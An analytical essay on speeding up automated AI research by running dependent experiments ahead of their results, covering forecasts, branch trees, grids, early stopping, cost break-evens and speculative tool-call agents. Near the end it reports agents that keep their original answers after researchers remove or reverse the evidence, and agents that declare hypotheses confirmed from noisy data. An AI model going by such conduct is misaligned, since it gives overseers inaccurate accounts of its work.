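If each forecast is 90 percent accurate, the chance that 12 in a row are all right is only 28 percent. A laboratory that skipped all 12 experiments would probably end up with at least one wrong choice in its recipe and not know which. If it instead relies on each forecast only for the two days it takes to run the experiment, and starts the later experiments in the meantime, it still finishes in 4.2 days on average and has tested every choice.

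In other cases the laboratory should run a predictable experiment and also wait for the result. Suppose it is about to start a training run that uses as much compute as 1,000 ordinary experiments, and it is 99 percent sure that the recipe is stable. Skipping a final test would waste ten experiments' worth of compute on average, so the test is worth running. Starting the training run early would put the same compute at risk until the test finished, so waiting two days for the result may be better.

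The objection is right about compute but has little to do with speed. Suppose Laboratory B has the usual 12 experiments and can forecast six of the results at 99 percent and the other six at 65 percent. If it runs all of them ahead along a single path, it finishes in about 6 days and uses about 24 experiments. If it skips the six predictable ones, it finishes in about 5.5 days and uses 11, with a 6 percent chance of an undetected mistake. Skipping saves more than half the compute but only half a day, because the experiments with predictable results were hardly delaying the project.

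Skipping also lowers average forecast accuracy. Laboratory B's falls from 82 to 65 percent, although it forecasts the remaining experiments as well as before. The same should happen wherever researchers choose experiments well, since they avoid the ones whose answers they already know. In Kanke's test, experiments that extended the original paper in non-obvious ways passed their thresholds less often than the others. A benchmark full of routine changes will therefore tend to overstate how well a model can forecast the experiments that a good laboratory needs to run.

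## Redesigning the experiments so that fewer branches are needed

A laboratory that can't forecast a result can sometimes design its experiments so that fewer different follow-up experiments are possible. Each way of doing this works only under certain conditions.

### Running what every result will need

Some experiments will be useful however the current one turns out. *Branch Effect Reduction Techniques* illustrates the same idea with a seven-line program. Line 1 tests whether two numbers are equal, and line 2 runs only if they are. The program reaches lines 3 to 7 either way. Processors usually treat everything after a test as dependent on it, but a processor that detects that only line 2 depends on this test can start lines 3 to 7 immediately, without guessing the result.

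On its own, this method makes programs 2.1 times faster than running one instruction at a time, compared with 1.6 times for waiting at every branch. It helps much more when combined with guessing, because a wrong guess then invalidates only the work that depended on it.

Suppose four of the laboratory's 12 experiments don't depend on the others. For example, one of the four might compare two ways of filtering the training data, if the same filter is better with both optimizers. The laboratory can start all four on the first morning, which leaves eight serial steps and cuts the project from 24 days to 16 without adding any experiments. If it also runs the serial steps four at a time, covering every possible result, it finishes in four days with 34 experiments, instead of six days with 45.

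Branches can also merge further along. If Experiment 3 depends on Experiment 2's result but not on Experiment 1's, it needs two versions instead of four. In a chain where every experiment depends only on the previous result, each step after the first needs two versions. All 12 steps can then run in one round of 1 + 2 × 11 = 23 experiments, instead of 4,095.

When each experiment starts from a recipe that contains all the earlier decisions, a laboratory can merge branches only if those decisions don't affect one another. The laboratory has to know this in advance, and in training recipes the decisions often do affect one another. For instance, a laboratory that tuned the learning rate before choosing the optimizer might have to tune it again.

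### Testing combinations in a grid

Training every combination of *k* yes-or-no changes in one round does not by itself save any runs compared with the full tree. There are 2^k combinations, or 4,096 for 12 changes, and the tree trains all of them except the original recipe, which the laboratory has already trained. In the optimizer example, the three runs of the first round and the old AdamW model together make a complete two-by-two grid of optimizers and learning rates.

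Assuming that each change moves the error by the same amount whatever else is in the recipe, a laboratory can test k changes with only k + 1 runs, one of the original recipe and one for each change alone. It then adopts every change that helped. For 12 changes, that is 13 runs instead of the 4,096 needed to test every combination. If changes can interact, but only in pairs, the laboratory needs 1 + k + k(k − 1)/2 runs, or 79 for 12 changes.

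A laboratory rarely knows beforehand which of these cases applies, but it can check by testing the 12 changes separately in the first round, then training one recipe with all the changes that helped in the second. If that recipe improves by about the sum of the separate gains, the project finishes in four days with 13 new runs. Covering every possible result would take 126 runs to finish in the same time. If the combined gain falls well short of that sum, some of the changes interfere with each other, and finding out which ones takes more rounds. The check also can't detect a change that doesn't help alone but would have helped in combination with others.

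SkyPilot's 16-GPU agent ran grids of 10 to 13 experiments at a time. One grid combined three values of weight decay, a setting that keeps the model's parameters small, with four learning rates, for 12 runs in five minutes. An agent with one GPU would more likely tune one setting and then the other, which takes six runs but can miss the best pair if the settings interact.

The evidence on whether improvements add up is mixed. Karpathy applied all 20 of his agent's improvements to a larger model, and it trained 11 percent faster, according to Fortune. But the agent had found each improvement with the earlier ones already in place, so this doesn't show that testing the 20 separately would have given the same result. In *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) had six agents improve the same training script without seeing one another's work. Those that made progress ended up with incompatible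 recipes, so their gains could not be combined.

### Searching a range at many points

Suppose the laboratory wants the highest learning rate at which training stays stable. With one machine, it tries the middle of the range, discards half the range and repeats. With *P* machines, it tries *P* evenly spaced rates at once. These divide the range into *P* + 1 pieces, and the answer lies in the piece between the highest tested rate that was stable and the lowest that was not.

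Fifteen machines therefore cut the range to a sixteenth in one round, while one machine would need four rounds. This is again the full tree, because the 15 rates are the midpoint and all the rates that the laboratory might have tried second (two), third (four) and fourth (eight). The number of steps covered again grows only logarithmically with the number of machines, so covering a fifth step in the same round takes 31 machines.

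Searching for the best value is a little harder than searching for a limit. The true minimum could lie on either side of whichever of the 15 points has the lowest error, so the laboratory has to keep the pieces on both sides and narrows the range only to an eighth. If it searches two settings together, 16 runs allow only four values of each.

Random variation between training runs also limits how finely a laboratory can search. SkyPilot's agent tested a setting of the Muon optimizer at five values from 0.95 to 0.99 in one wave. The best value lowered the error by about 0.001 bits per byte, the largest improvement that late in the session. On the same training task, Gao and colleagues found that repeating a recipe with a different random starting point typically changes the error by 0.0007. The gains in SkyPilot's last 200 or so experiments were below 0.0001 each, far too small to distinguish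 from random variation in single runs. At that stage, spare machines are more useful for repeating runs than for trying more values.

### Starting branches as short trials

A speculative experiment takes less compute if the laboratory can stop it early. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents do this. It gives the agents research questions and simulated GPUs, which replay recorded training runs at their original speed.

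One question was which of nine optimizers to adopt. An optimizer had to train at most 25 percent longer than the current one and have a clearly lower error at step 1,000. Eight of the nine fail this test within the first half hour of a run. An engineer who stopped those eight and finished only the runs that still mattered would need 4.0 hours. Claude Opus 5.5 completed all 50 available runs and took 19.0 hours to reach the same answer. The AI calls cost about $2 and the GPU time about $520. (The four-hour schedule has a slight advantage, because it uses advance knowledge of which optimizer will pass.)

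Telling agents to keep every GPU busy raised the share of GPU time that two models spent on unneeded work from 21 to 26 percent across nine tasks. It worked better to have the agent write a plan before anything ran, listing the early results that would make other jobs unnecessary. An ordinary program then started the jobs in order and cancelled those the agent ruled out. Across five models, this removed more than 80 percent of the extra time, although Pakhomov and colleagues had chosen these tasks because agents wasted time on them.

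In another task, the agent had to find methods of compressing a language model's working memory that barely lower its scores. Half an hour in, one method scored 59.96 against the uncompressed model's 62.42, a larger gap than the two points the rule allowed. A helper agent rejected the method seven seconds later, and the program dropped the method's remaining jobs, including one that would have run for 8.1 hours. The agent answered in 4.5 hours with the plan, compared with 9.7 hours for the same model without it.

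A laboratory could write the same kind of plan for experiments it runs ahead. If it starts all 15 experiments of a four-step tree and partial results settle Experiment 1 after half a day, it can stop the seven experiments on the losing side. This saves three quarters of the compute those seven would have used, or about a third of the round's total.

Short trials help even more on the main chain, because they shorten each round. If the first fifth of each two-day run were enough to choose the next experiment, the 12-experiment chain would take less than five days on one machine, without speculation. If the laboratory doesn't fully trust the early reading, it can still start the next experiment and let the first run finish as a check. This is still running ahead, but with a forecast based on the first fifth of the run.

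Early stopping was safe in the optimizer task because the rule depended on quantities that appear early in a run. It is riskier when the rule depends on final error, because rankings can change late in training. This happened in a mild form with SkyPilot's agent, which screened ideas on H100 GPUs and repeated the best two or three on faster H200s, which fit about 9 percent more training updates into the same five minutes. One learning-rate setting sometimes won on the H100s but always lost on the H200s. If 9 percent more training can reverse a ranking, a trial a fifth as long could easily produce the wrong one.

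Agents also don't always plan to stop early. One task offered 49 training runs and needed about 24. Of the 48 plans, 21 included no step to check whether the question was already settled.

### Preparing every branch and running only one

A laboratory with cheap AI labor but little compute can still prepare follow-up scripts for every likely result, then run only the one it needs. The old mainframes similarly fetched instructions from both sides of a branch but executed only one. Preparing scripts early saves little of the total time when each run takes two days, but it saves a larger share when runs are short or agents are slow to write the scripts.

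In SkyPilot's setup, having the next script ready for either result would shorten the single-GPU cycle from about six minutes to little more than five. AI calls for the whole session cost about $9 of a total bill just under $300, so preparing two scripts for every one used would have added at most 3 percent to the bill. The potential time saving was larger for Gao and colleagues' agents, which took 9.7 minutes per experiment on one GPU, although training took only five.

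In the four-day *Athanor* campaign, preparing scripts ahead of results would have wasted money. GPUs spent less than 1 percent of their hours idle while waiting for an agent, and those idle hours were worth about $100. AI calls made up 9 percent of the roughly $11,800 bill, so preparing twice as many scripts could have added as much as $1,000. Most systems are probably somewhere in between. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that experiments took 67 to 83 percent of three agents' total time, so even perfect preparation could have saved at most a third of that total.

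Cheap AI labor may be more useful for catching errors before a run starts. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,197 trials on three training tasks. Only 45 improved the recipe, 592 gave valid results that were no better, and 560, nearly half, crashed, exceeded the time limit or broke another rule. On at least one of the tasks, agents could already check a script's syntax and size before submitting it, so catching more of these failures would probably require short test runs.

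### Why high failure rates help

When most changes fail, predicting that each one will fail is usually correct, as it was in Karpathy's run. In 2026, Red Hat, a software company, ran his program on one GPU for more than 20 hours. The agent tried 198 changes one at a time and kept 29, so the same prediction would have been right about 85 percent of the time.

Suppose a laboratory tests 16 of those ideas at once, all starting from the current recipe, and lists them in the order the single-GPU agent would have tried them. If the first idea fails, the agent tries the second on the same recipe, which is a run the laboratory has already done. The laboratory's runs keep matching the agent's until an idea succeeds. If the fifth is the first to work, the round has completed five of the agent's steps. The other 11 runs used a recipe that is now out of date, so the laboratory has to repeat them on the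 new one.

This is single-path speculation with the same forecast at every step, like the samplers that assume every proposal will be rejected. The expected number of steps per round is

(1 − 0.854^16) / (1 − 0.854) ≈ 6.3

At that rate, the 198 ideas would take about 32 rounds, or a little over three hours instead of 20. The laboratory would carry out about 500 runs instead of 198.

Even with unlimited GPUs, the laboratory would average at most 6.8 steps per round (198 steps / 29 rounds). Failures can run in parallel, but each round ends at the first success, so 29 successes take about 29 rounds however many ideas the laboratory tests at once.

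| Run | Ideas tried | Kept | Cap on steps per round | Steps with 16 at once | Improvements per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Hat | 198 | 29 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 0.92 |
| Gao and colleagues, from a tuned recipe | 93 | 7 | 13 | 9.5 | 0.71 |
| Ning and colleagues, three tasks | 1,197 | 45 | 27 | 12 | 0.46 |
| Karpathy | 700 | 20 | 35 | 13 | 0.37 |

The last three columns are calculations, and the final one shows that with a high failure rate, the laboratory gets through more ideas per round but finds fewer improvements. In the extreme case, a single agent that Gao and colleagues started from the same tuned recipe failed 100 times out of 100, so its experiments could all have run at once, but none would have improved the recipe.

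The calculation assumes that the agent would propose the same ideas in the same order whatever the results, but agents learn from failures. In one test, Ning and colleagues hid the record of earlier trials from their agents, and the number of improvements in 200 trials fell from 16 to 3. Running a batch of 16 ideas at once hides far fewer results from the agent, but the later ideas in the batch will still be worse than those it would have chosen after seeing the first few fail.

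It also assumes that every idea has the same chance of success and takes the same time to test. SkyPilot's agent made about three quarters of its progress in its first 200 experiments, so a real project would probably complete fewer steps per round early on and more later. Some of the changes an agent keeps may have helped only by chance. Gao and colleagues' system reruns any change that gives a small improvement with a new random starting point before accepting it, which adds another wait.

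However, repeating every run after the first success is often unnecessary. At Red Hat's success rate, a batch of 16 runs contains an average of 2.3 successes. If their effects add up, the laboratory can adopt them all and count all 16 steps as finished. Such a project would then finish an average of between 6.3 and 16 steps per batch, depending on how much the changes interact.

### Measurements of parallel research agents

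Most published figures for parallel research measure experiments per hour. SkyPilot's agent submitted about 910 experiments in eight hours, and about 700 gave valid results. SkyPilot reports a ninefold speed-up over a simulated single-GPU agent. This equals the ratio of the two agents' throughputs, so the comparison seems to assume that both would need the same number of experiments.

An agent that runs one experiment at a time might not test all six model widths that the parallel agent tried in one wave. It might find a good width in three tries or, as SkyPilot suggests, give up after one disappointing result.

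Gao and colleagues ran a real single-agent search on the same training task. It reached an error of 0.977 within 83 experiments, while SkyPilot's agent needed about 420. At SkyPilot's rates, 83 experiments take about eight hours on one GPU, and 420 take nearly five hours on 16, so the 16 GPUs made the search less than twice as fast. This comparison is a little unfair to SkyPilot because its agent started from a worse recipe. Comparing the amount of improvement instead gives a speedup of nearly four times, which is still well short of nine.

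Gao and colleagues also measured throughput by timing their own team of agents with different numbers of GPUs. The average time per experiment fell from 9.7 minutes with one GPU to 6.4 with two and 4.4 with four, a speed-up of 2.18 times. The gain was less than fourfold because the agents' reasoning took as long as before. If about three minutes per experiment can't shrink, more GPUs would never make the team more than three or four times faster.

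Ning and colleagues got closer to the ideal speedup. In a contest to train the best small language model within strict size and time limits, ten specialist agents completed 18.15 trials an hour and a single agent completed 2.26, which is about 80 percent of a perfect tenfold gain. Trials count whether or not they built on the latest result, so this doesn't show that the agents completed a chain of dependent experiments eight times faster.

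In 200 trials each, the team found 16 improvements and the single agent found 14, and the team's final recipe was better. At the measured rates, 200 trials would take the team about 11 hours and the single agent about 88. On this task, then, most of the team's extra throughput seems to have led to faster progress, which is expected when more than 90 percent of changes fail. However, this comparison is based on only one run of each kind.

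Hambardzumyan and colleagues found a similar gain on 30 Kaggle contests. Their system beat an average of 60 percent of human entries after three hours on eight GPUs, about the same as the 57 percent it beat after 24 hours on one. Going from four GPUs to eight made almost no difference after the first day. The extra GPUs raised the final score only when later experiments could use earlier results. Eight workers that started every solution from scratch levelled off at about the same score as a single GPU, while eight that built on one another's solutions kept improving.

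Outside model training, *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes agents that learned to make toast in a simulated kitchen. Four agents in four copies of the kitchen scored 92.2 after 4.9 hours, while a single agent scored 63.3 after 13.7 hours.

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with four parallel agents on the same total budget. The four did 10 to 21 percent better on three tasks but no better on Karpathy's training task, where both setups averaged an error of 0.980. The four may well have finished sooner, since each had only a quarter of the budget, but the paper compared spending rather than hours.

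The paper attributes the lack of progress to the agents' accumulated history. The agents made smaller and smaller edits as sessions grew longer. A team that shared its results and periodically restarted from its best recipe, with everything else erased, reached 0.961. If a laboratory runs 16 ideas at once, some may be only minor variations on others.

Tools for running experiments in parallel can also make results worse. In *ResearchGym* (2026), one tool let agents launch several training runs at once and check on them later. One agent started three jobs whose logs stayed empty, and its final method scored zero in all 11 repetitions. Agents with the tool spent their time fixing coordination problems and did worse than those that ran one job at a time.

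### Chains in which each result changes the question

The model-training tasks in these studies suit parallel work unusually well because many of the runs last only a few minutes, a program scores them, and a result usually changes only the recipe that the next experiment starts from. Ning and colleagues note that their agents combined and repaired known techniques, and that the method is less suited to questions that no program can score.

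In one of their own tasks, later experiments depended more heavily on earlier ones. The goal was to train the best language model in a fixed time. An agent found that the code for the model's attention layers, which relate each word to earlier ones, was slow, and rewrote it. Training then finished early, so later trials used the spare time to train on more text. The first of these trials brought more than half of the total gain. Others increased the amount of text further and adjusted the training schedule to suit.

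An agent planning ahead on the first day would have had no reason to list the longer training run, because the run would not have fitted into the time limit. The first result made this new experiment possible, rather than only determining which of two prepared follow-ups to run. None of these studies measures how much faster parallel agents get through a long chain of experiments in which each result makes the next one possible.

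## Deciding whether the time saved is worth the extra compute

Suppose the project has a probability *q* of needing a speculative experiment. If it does, starting early saves time worth *V*. If it doesn't, the laboratory has wasted compute worth *C*. The experiment is worth starting early if

q × V > (1 − q) × C

The right-hand side leaves out the cases where the project needs the experiment, because the laboratory would have run it anyway. Solving for *q* gives a break-even probability of C / (V + C). *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (Fareed, 2026) uses the same rule to decide when an AI agent should start a step early.

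Whether to start a run early depends on how much the machines cost per hour compared with the value of finishing an hour sooner. The length of the experiment doesn't matter, because it changes the possible saving and the possible waste equally. A run that starts two days early saves two days if the project needs it and wastes two days of GPU time if not.

Suppose an hour is worth $100, Fareed's example of an analyst's wage, and a GPU costs $3.49 an hour, the price in the *Athanor* campaign.

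| GPUs per experiment | GPU cost per hour | Break-even probability | Longest chain worth running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.49 | 3% | 18 |
| 8 | $28 | 22% | 8 |
| 64 | $223 | 69% | 2 |
| 1,000 | $3,490 | 97% | 1 |

At $100 per hour saved, a five-minute trial on one GPU saves about $8 of time if the project needs it and wastes 29 cents of compute if it doesn't, so it is worth starting early even if the chance of needing it is only one in 30. A two-week training run on 1,000 GPUs uses about $1.2 million of compute and could save only $33,600 of time, so the laboratory would have to be 97 percent sure of needing it. If an hour were worth $10,000, a 26 percent chance of needing the run would be enough.

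The last column is based on forecasts that are right 82 percent of the time, and it includes the first experiment, which the project is certain to need. The chance of needing an experiment falls with each step ahead, to 25 percent for the eighth and 20 percent for the ninth. With eight GPUs per experiment, the break-even probability is 22 percent, so the chain should stop after the eighth experiment.

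In fact it should stop a little sooner. The rule treats every needed experiment as saving a full round, which is right for the first speculative experiment but too generous for later ones. If the laboratory leaves out the eighth experiment, the project will reach it in the next round along with several others, so the delay is only a fraction of a round. A more exact method is to minimise the total cost of each completed step:

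(value of one round's time + compute for all the experiments in it) / steps per round

For two-day runs on eight GPUs, running one experiment at a time costs $6,140 per step, including $4,800 for the time it takes. The simple rule gives a chain of eight, which costs about $3,510 per step. A chain of five is the cheapest, at about $3,290, so the rule makes the chain too long but adds only about $220 per step.

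GPU prices matter more. Pakhomov and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $6.88 an hour. At that price, the break-even probability for an eight-GPU experiment would rise from 22 to 36 percent.

### What else the machines could do

If a laboratory owns its machines, the real cost of a speculative experiment is the opportunity cost, meaning the other work those machines could have done. Fareed's rule assumes that a laboratory can always rent extra capacity, and Fareed lists the case of a fixed number of machines as an open problem.

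Fifteen machines on one chain complete about 4 steps per round if they cover every possible result, or 5.5 if the laboratory has 82 percent accurate forecasts and uses them well. Fifteen machines on 15 separate lines of research complete 15 steps per round, because every experiment is certain to be useful, but each line still advances only one step per round. Putting several machines on each of a few lines is a compromise between the two.

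| Separate chains | Machines on each | Steps per round on each chain | Steps per round in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 15 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Suppose the laboratory has 15 projects, each a chain of 12 two-day experiments. If it runs them side by side, all 15 finish on day 24. If it instead puts every machine on one project at a time and runs four steps at once, covering every possible result, the first project finishes on day 6, the second on day 12 and the last on day 90. Three projects finish earlier than they would side by side, one finishes on the same day and 11 finish later.

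Even with good forecasts, concentrating all 15 machines on one chain gains only 4.5 steps per round on that chain and loses 14 on the others. For this to be worthwhile, a step on that chain has to be worth about three times as much as a step on the others. Moving only two extra machines to it gains 1.5 steps and loses 2, so a step there needs to be worth only a third more.

This assumes that the laboratory has 15 questions worth answering. If the fifteenth is much less interesting than the first, running ahead on the first gives up less. It gives up nothing if the machines would otherwise be idle, but a well-run laboratory may have few idle machines. In the *Athanor* campaign, jobs occupied the GPUs for 93 percent of the available hours, so running ahead could have used at most 7 percent without displacing other jobs.

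### When speed on one chain is worth more

An hour saved isn't always worth the same amount. If a paper is due in ten days and needs the 12-experiment chain, cutting the work from 24 days to 12 still misses the deadline. Cutting it to eight meets the deadline, and cutting it to six leaves two more days for writing. The laboratory should run three steps per round, with seven machines, or not run ahead at all.

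When laboratories are racing, the value of saving time depends on how close they are. A laboratory that is a year ahead gains little from extending its lead by a week. Two laboratories that are a few days apart may each have good reason to triple their compute, but if both do, neither gets ahead and both pay for experiments they don't use.

Speed is also worth more when a lot of other work depends on the result. If 20 projects are waiting for a result to choose an optimizer, and each hour of delay costs each project $100, saving an hour is worth $2,000. The break-even probability for a 64-GPU experiment then falls from 69 percent to 10 percent. A laboratory with spare machines should probably look first for the experiment whose result the most people are waiting for.

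### Agents that start their next step early

Some AI agents already run ahead on a much shorter timescale. An agent that writes software or answers customers spends much of its time waiting for tools, such as test suites and web searches. A small, fast model can predict the agent's next action so that a program can start that action early.

*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) tested this on chess games between two language models. While one player was choosing its move, a faster version of the model guessed what the move would be, and the other player started working out replies. With three guesses per move, one was right 54.7 percent of the time, and games took 19.5 percent less time. In a simulated online shop, the guesses matched between 22 and 38 percent of the agent's tool calls. A system that guesses only one step ahead can't save more than half the time, because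 after each right guess it has to wait for the whole of the next step.

Fareed's method puts prices on the compute and the time saved. In one example, a step that costs 1.65 cents could save five seconds, worth 5 cents. If the guess has a 73 percent chance of being right, starting early gains 3.2 cents on average, and at 40 percent it still gains 1 cent. In another example, with equally likely branches, starting early is no longer worthwhile when there are more than five branches. Fareed checked these calculations only on simulated data and did not measure any actual time saved. The method includes a useful trial stage in which the system makes guesses and starts steps early but uses only the results of the normal process. A laboratory could test its own forecasts this way before relying on them.

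Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AOSPEC*, found that 17 percent of an agent's tool calls took up 97 percent of its waiting time. They also measured how quickly guesses fail with depth. Earlier methods needed the whole chain of predicted actions to be right, which happened 20.9 percent of the time for one step, 2.4 percent for three and 1.2 percent for five. (If errors were independent, five in a row would be right only about 0.04 percent of the time, so some stretches are much more predictable than others.)

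AOSpec avoids the chain by guessing a slow action that the agent will eventually take, such as running the tests, without guessing what comes before it. It can use the result if the agent later takes that action and the files haven't changed. AOSpec also guesses what slow tools will return, and ranks these guesses by probability multiplied by the time a correct guess would save. This ranking hid 60.5 seconds of waiting per task, compared with 47.6 for ranking by probability alone. These figures come from replaying recorded sessions, and the total saving ranged from 11.8 percent with a slow main model to 32.5 percent with a very fast one.

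In *TomasuLLM*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) made live agents 1.27 to 1.35 times faster on three sets of programming tasks. The system can draft six actions in a row, but no more than four were accepted in any chain. The speed-up rose steadily with the accuracy of the guesses, and the trend implies that running ahead would stop saving time if fewer than about 20 percent were right.

| System | Right guesses | Time saved | Extra resources | After a wrong guess |
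|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, chess | 54.7% with three guesses | 19.5% | up to about 2.6 times the calls to the main model | stop the unused calls |
| Fareed | 40% and 73% assumed in examples | none measured | 1.65 cents per wrong guess in one example | run the step again with the right input |
| Chen and colleagues | 20.9% one step ahead | 11.8–32.5% | up to eight copies of the workspace, and two GPUs for guessing | delete the copy |
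| Yu and colleagues | 42% | 21–26% | 90% more GPU time, 56% more processor time | delete the copy, in 0.5 to 5 seconds |

(The figure of 2.6 comes from the cost formula in *Speculative Actions*, if the three guesses always differ and making them is free.)

All four run ahead only on actions they can undo. Fareed's method never runs ahead on a step that sends an email or charges a card unless the system can hold the message or payment until it has checked the guess. AOSpec and TomasuLLM let the early action change files, but only in a private copy of the workspace.

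Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the GPU time their system uses for guessing could serve roughly one more agent. Two agents at normal speed would get more done than one agent running 1.3 times faster, so the system makes sense mainly when somebody is waiting for that one agent to finish.

### Why a training run is a harder bet than a tool call

These agents can benefit from running ahead even when more than half their guesses are wrong, because each wrong guess costs so little. In Fareed's example, a wrong guess wastes 1.65 cents. A two-day run on eight GPUs wastes about $1,340, roughly 80,000 times as much. Running ahead is harder to justify for training runs mainly because they use more hardware. A test suite typically occupies a processor or two, while a training run may occupy hundreds of GPUs. The length of the run matters less, since a longer run also saves more time. Yu and colleagues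 excluded the two tasks that needed GPUs from one of their benchmarks.

Agents, like processors, also produce much more data to learn from than a laboratory does. The long programming sessions that Yu and colleagues studied averaged 266 actions each, which is more than the number of two-day experiments that can be run one after another in a year. Designers can use this data to train a model specifically for guessing.

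Some results are also hard to guess. Chen and colleagues give training metrics as an example of something an agent can learn only by running the code.

Speculative training runs have some advantages over speculative tool calls. Forecasters choosing between two outcomes are right more often than systems that have to guess an exact command. A discarded training run usually leaves only files behind. Setup time can cancel out the benefit of speculating on a one-second tool call, but it hardly matters for a two-day training run.

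A laboratory can also use the waiting time to plan, without risking any training runs. When the ASAP system of Guo and colleagues predicts a score wrongly, it repeats only the planning, so the round takes no longer than it would have without the prediction. *IdleSpec* (2026) describes agents that draft plans while their code runs. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning contests, running code took more than 12.5 times as long as reasoning, which left plenty of time for drafting. The extra planning raised the agents' medal rate by up to 9.1 percent. Agents did best when they treated the drafts as suggestions, because they could do worse when they had to follow a plan written before the result was known.

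### How running ahead goes wrong

The most obvious failure is wasting GPU time without finishing any sooner. A laboratory won't notice this by checking whether its GPUs are busy. In the optimizer task where Claude Opus 5.5 took 19 hours instead of four, the GPUs were busy 93 percent of the time. ComputeWise therefore divides the time to a correct answer by the time a careful schedule would take on the same GPUs, which gives that run a score of 4.8.

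Across nine tasks, agents without help spent 52 percent of their GPU time on work needed for the answer and 22 percent on unnecessary work, and left the GPUs idle for the other 26 percent. One run in four took at least twice as long as the careful schedule. Pakhomov and colleagues chose tasks on which agents waste time, so these figures are probably worse than average.

A laboratory that runs ahead should expect a lot of unneeded work. With 15 machines on one chain and 82 percent accurate forecasts, 63 percent of experiments are unneeded even when everything goes to plan. Unneeded work is a warning sign only when progress is also slow. If the laboratory keeps completing fewer steps per round than its forecasts imply, the forecasts are overconfident or the experiments aren't starting on time.

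Starting jobs late can delay results by hours. In one ComputeWise task, Opus 5.5 ran the same 16 training jobs in three separate attempts. The fastest attempt took 1.74 hours and the slowest took 3.68, because in the slowest all four GPUs sat idle for two hours between batches. In three other tasks, a single evaluation took 8.1 hours, far longer than the rest, and agents typically started it 3.4 hours in. A laboratory could make the same mistake by queuing the one experiment it is certain to need behind speculative ones.

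Building later work on a wrong guess without noticing is worse. *Agon* (2026), which describes an automated research system, reports that agents treated a quick five-episode test as a finished result and declared a hypothesis confirmed when the data were indistinguishable from noise. If an agent makes this kind of mistake with Experiment 1, every later experiment may start from the wrong recipe. A sign of this mistake is a recipe that contains a change no completed run supports.

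Accepting several steps after checking only the first carries a similar risk. In *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (Liu and Kundu, 2026), the system accepts a whole drafted chain of actions if the agent's next action matches the first one in the chain. This cut the time by 44.9 percent on one benchmark, but the agent completed slightly fewer tasks. TomasuLLM instead checks every step, and if it guessed a result wrongly, it discards whatever it drafted based on that guess. A laboratory can do the same by recording which results each speculative run assumes and having a program cancel the run when one of them turns out to be false.

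Agents sometimes see the right result but stick to their forecast anyway. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), researchers gave agents data-analysis questions and then removed the evidence for the correct answer. Agents based on Claude noticed, but often gave the original answer anyway, and still earned 77 percent of the benchmark's credit. They often kept their answers even when the researchers reversed the evidence. *EvoSCM* (2026) cites earlier work showing that agents rarely revise a hypothesis after evidence refutes it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) has a label for the point at which an agent settles on an unsupported answer and refuses to revise it.

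This is especially dangerous for a laboratory that runs ahead, because the follow-up to the predicted result is already running and it's tempting to keep it. The laboratory can catch the problem by checking whether the next experiment changed when its forecast was wrong, which requires a written forecast. In the *LoopTitan* (2026) project, researchers and agents registered predictions before the results in 11 of 12 studies. Before each launch, the project also added up the GPU hours used so far, including failed runs, and a researcher had to approve any launch that would exceed the budget.

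The last failure is spending attention on speculative runs that the project no longer needs. A round of 15 experiments produces 15 sets of logs, and if a speculative run crashes, somebody may spend a morning fixing it before finding out that the project doesn't need it. A laboratory has this problem if people or agents are repairing and discussing runs whose assumptions have already failed. In ComputeWise, the program that manages the jobs wakes the agent only when a result needs judging. A laboratory could likewise leave speculative results unread until earlier results show which ones it needs.

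## Estimating how much running ahead could speed up automated AI research

A laboratory can estimate its own speed-up by first measuring the share of calendar time it spends waiting for results that decide what to do next. It then calculates the steps per round from the number of experiments it can run at once, the branching factor and its forecast accuracy. Running ahead shortens only the waiting, so the estimate leaves the rest of the project's time unchanged.

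### How much of the time is waiting

In the *Athanor* campaign of October 2026, four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight GPUs, spent 104 hours training a small raw language model to reason and follow instructions. They raised its average score on six tasks from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 of the version its developer had released.

The agents spent 87 percent of their time waiting for jobs and about 9 percent reasoning and running commands. Reasoning alone took 3.6 percent. A typical reinforcement-learning job took 1.6 hours and testing the result took another 26 minutes, so a round lasted about two hours. An agent's typical turn of work lasted four seconds.

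The 87 percent probably overstates how much waiting running ahead could remove. Each agent kept several jobs going, and jobs occupied the GPUs for 93 percent of the available hours, so some of the waiting was for a free machine. More machines would shorten that wait without any forecasting.

This was also a single campaign on a four-billion-parameter model, and the agents mostly combined known methods. It left out much of what slows research down, because a program scored every result and nobody had to approve an experiment, collect data from the outside world or persuade a colleague. Adding those delays would reduce the share of a project's time spent waiting for training runs, while two-week runs would increase it.

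### Amdahl's law

Speeding up one part of a job leaves the other parts as slow as before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate this on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* A three-hour shopping trip includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip takes 1.2 hours and is only 2.5 times as fast.

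Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a project spends a share *w* of its time waiting for dependent experiments, and running ahead completes *E* steps per round, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − w) + w / E)

With 10 experiments at once and 82 percent accuracy, best-first speculation completes 4.8 steps per round. A project like the *Athanor* campaign has about 90 hours of waiting and 14 hours of everything else. Running ahead would cut the waiting to 19 hours and the whole project to about 32, making it 3.2 times faster.

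People more often use the law to argue that AI will do little to speed up research. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, points out that if reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5 percent of a project's time, doing them 100 times faster saves less than 5 percent. Likewise, instant reasoning would have saved the *Athanor* agents at most 3.6 percent of their time. Running ahead is more promising because it shortens the part that takes longest.

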